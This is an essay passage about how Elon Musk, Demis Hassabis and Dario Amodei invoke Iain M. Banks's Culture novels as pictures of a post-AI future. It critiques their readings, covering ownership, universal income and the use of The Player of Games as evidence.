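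Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and an AI company, mentions the Culture novels most often. In 2018 he described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". He has also named several SpaceX craft after Culture ships, according to Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. Business Today's *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash* (2025) reports that he brought up the novels at an investment forum in November 2025, while predicting that money would vanish and jobs would become optional. Briefly's *Elon Musk says AI and robotics will make money 'irrelevant'* quotes him recommending them for a sense of "a probable positive AI future".

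The novels can help people imagine a positive future, but they can't show that it is probable. Musk borrows the Culture's abundance but not its form of ownership. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted his remark that money doesn't exist in the books. By June, when a second article in Fortune (2026) put his wealth above $1.1 trillion, he was proposing a "universal high income" for everyone else. An income requires money and somebody to pay it. Nobody in the Culture receives one, because nobody owns the Minds or the factories in a way that would let the owner charge for what they make. Banks called this "socialism within". A society where a few people owned the machines and paid everybody else would work very differently, even if the payments were generous.

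Musk has also suggested that people might give AI its purpose. According to Quartz, he compared this arrangement to the brain, where the thinking part keeps trying to satisfy the instincts. He reportedly called it the likeliest future and said it was based on the Culture. Banks gives humans a smaller role, because his Minds enjoy looking after people but would have plenty to do without them.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called the Culture series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people at almost any kind of thinking. Boucher and McAvan date his comments to between 2018 and 2023. In one, he said the books show the universe after humanity has built AI and lives alongside it. That picture leaves out how anyone gets there. The Culture's people don't come from Earth, and their ancestors worked out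 how to make machines kind thousands of years before the first novel begins. The series may well be the best picture available, but it can't help Hassabis's company much with the problem of building such machines safely.

Boucher and McAvan think the novels appeal to these men for a darker reason. Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, does wrong so that good will come of it, and in their view this helps an elite that distrusts democracy to excuse the harm it does on the way to a better future. They don't claim that the books cause anyone's behaviour. In the quotations they give, Musk, Bezos and Hassabis admire the books or the Culture as a whole, but none of them defends Special Circumstances, so the link to it is mostly the critics' interpretation.

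Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most specific use of a plot. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he recalls how Gurgeh beats the emperor of Azad at a game designed by a ruthlessly competitive society, and concludes from this that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". Boucher and McAvan say his reason is that AI cuts short competition and violence. In the passage quoted in the online discussion *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), Amodei gives a different reason, which is that these values are the sum of countless small decisions that have "clear moral force" and tend to bring people together.

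*The Player of Games* is a strange choice of evidence that cooperation wins in the long run, though the idea may well be true and history offers some support for it. Contact blackmailed Gurgeh into going, and he practised against a ship's Mind on the voyage, so fairness doesn't explain much of his victory. Even if he had gone willingly and nobody had deceived him, the victory would still be weak evidence, because Banks invented the game and decided who would win it.
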